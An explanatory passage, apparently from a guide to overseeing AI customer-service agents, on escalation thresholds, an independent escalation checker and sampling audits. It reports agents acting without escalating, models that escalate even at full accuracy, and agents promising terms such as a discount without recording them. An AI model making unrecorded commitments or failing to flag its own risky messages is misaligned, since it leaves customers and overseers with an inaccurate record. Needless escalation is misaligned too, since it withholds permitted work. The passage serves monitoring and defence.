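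Relying on an agent to flag its own risky messages is unsafe. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or escalate the case to a person. GPT-5-mini tended to act once accuracy passed about 53%, while two other models would usually have escalated even at 100%. If an error costs $5,000 and a check costs $4, the right threshold is 99.92%. Telling GPT-5-mini the relative costs and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct decisions from 65% to 87%. These were small or older models, but their differences are a good reason to test any agent's threshold before relying on it.

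A separate check is safer. *SCOPE* (2026) describes one that determines whether the whole conversation justified passing the customer to a person and whether the agent's last reply handed the customer over. If the two results differ, the agent made the wrong choice. A firm could use the same method before sending a reply by checking whether the thread now involves a change of terms and whether the agent has marked the reply for review.

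The firm can find some of the remaining mistakes by comparing its order records with its list of reviewed messages. If a price, delivery date or payment term changed and no reviewer approved a message about it, someone should read the thread. This won't reveal promises that the agent never entered in the records, such as the 10% discount for late delivery. To find those, someone has to read a random sample of the supposedly routine messages. If there are ten contract changes a month among about 9,000 updates, a monthly sample of 300 has only a 28% chance of including at least one. Over a year the chance rises to 98%, but by then the agent will have sent about 120 such changes.
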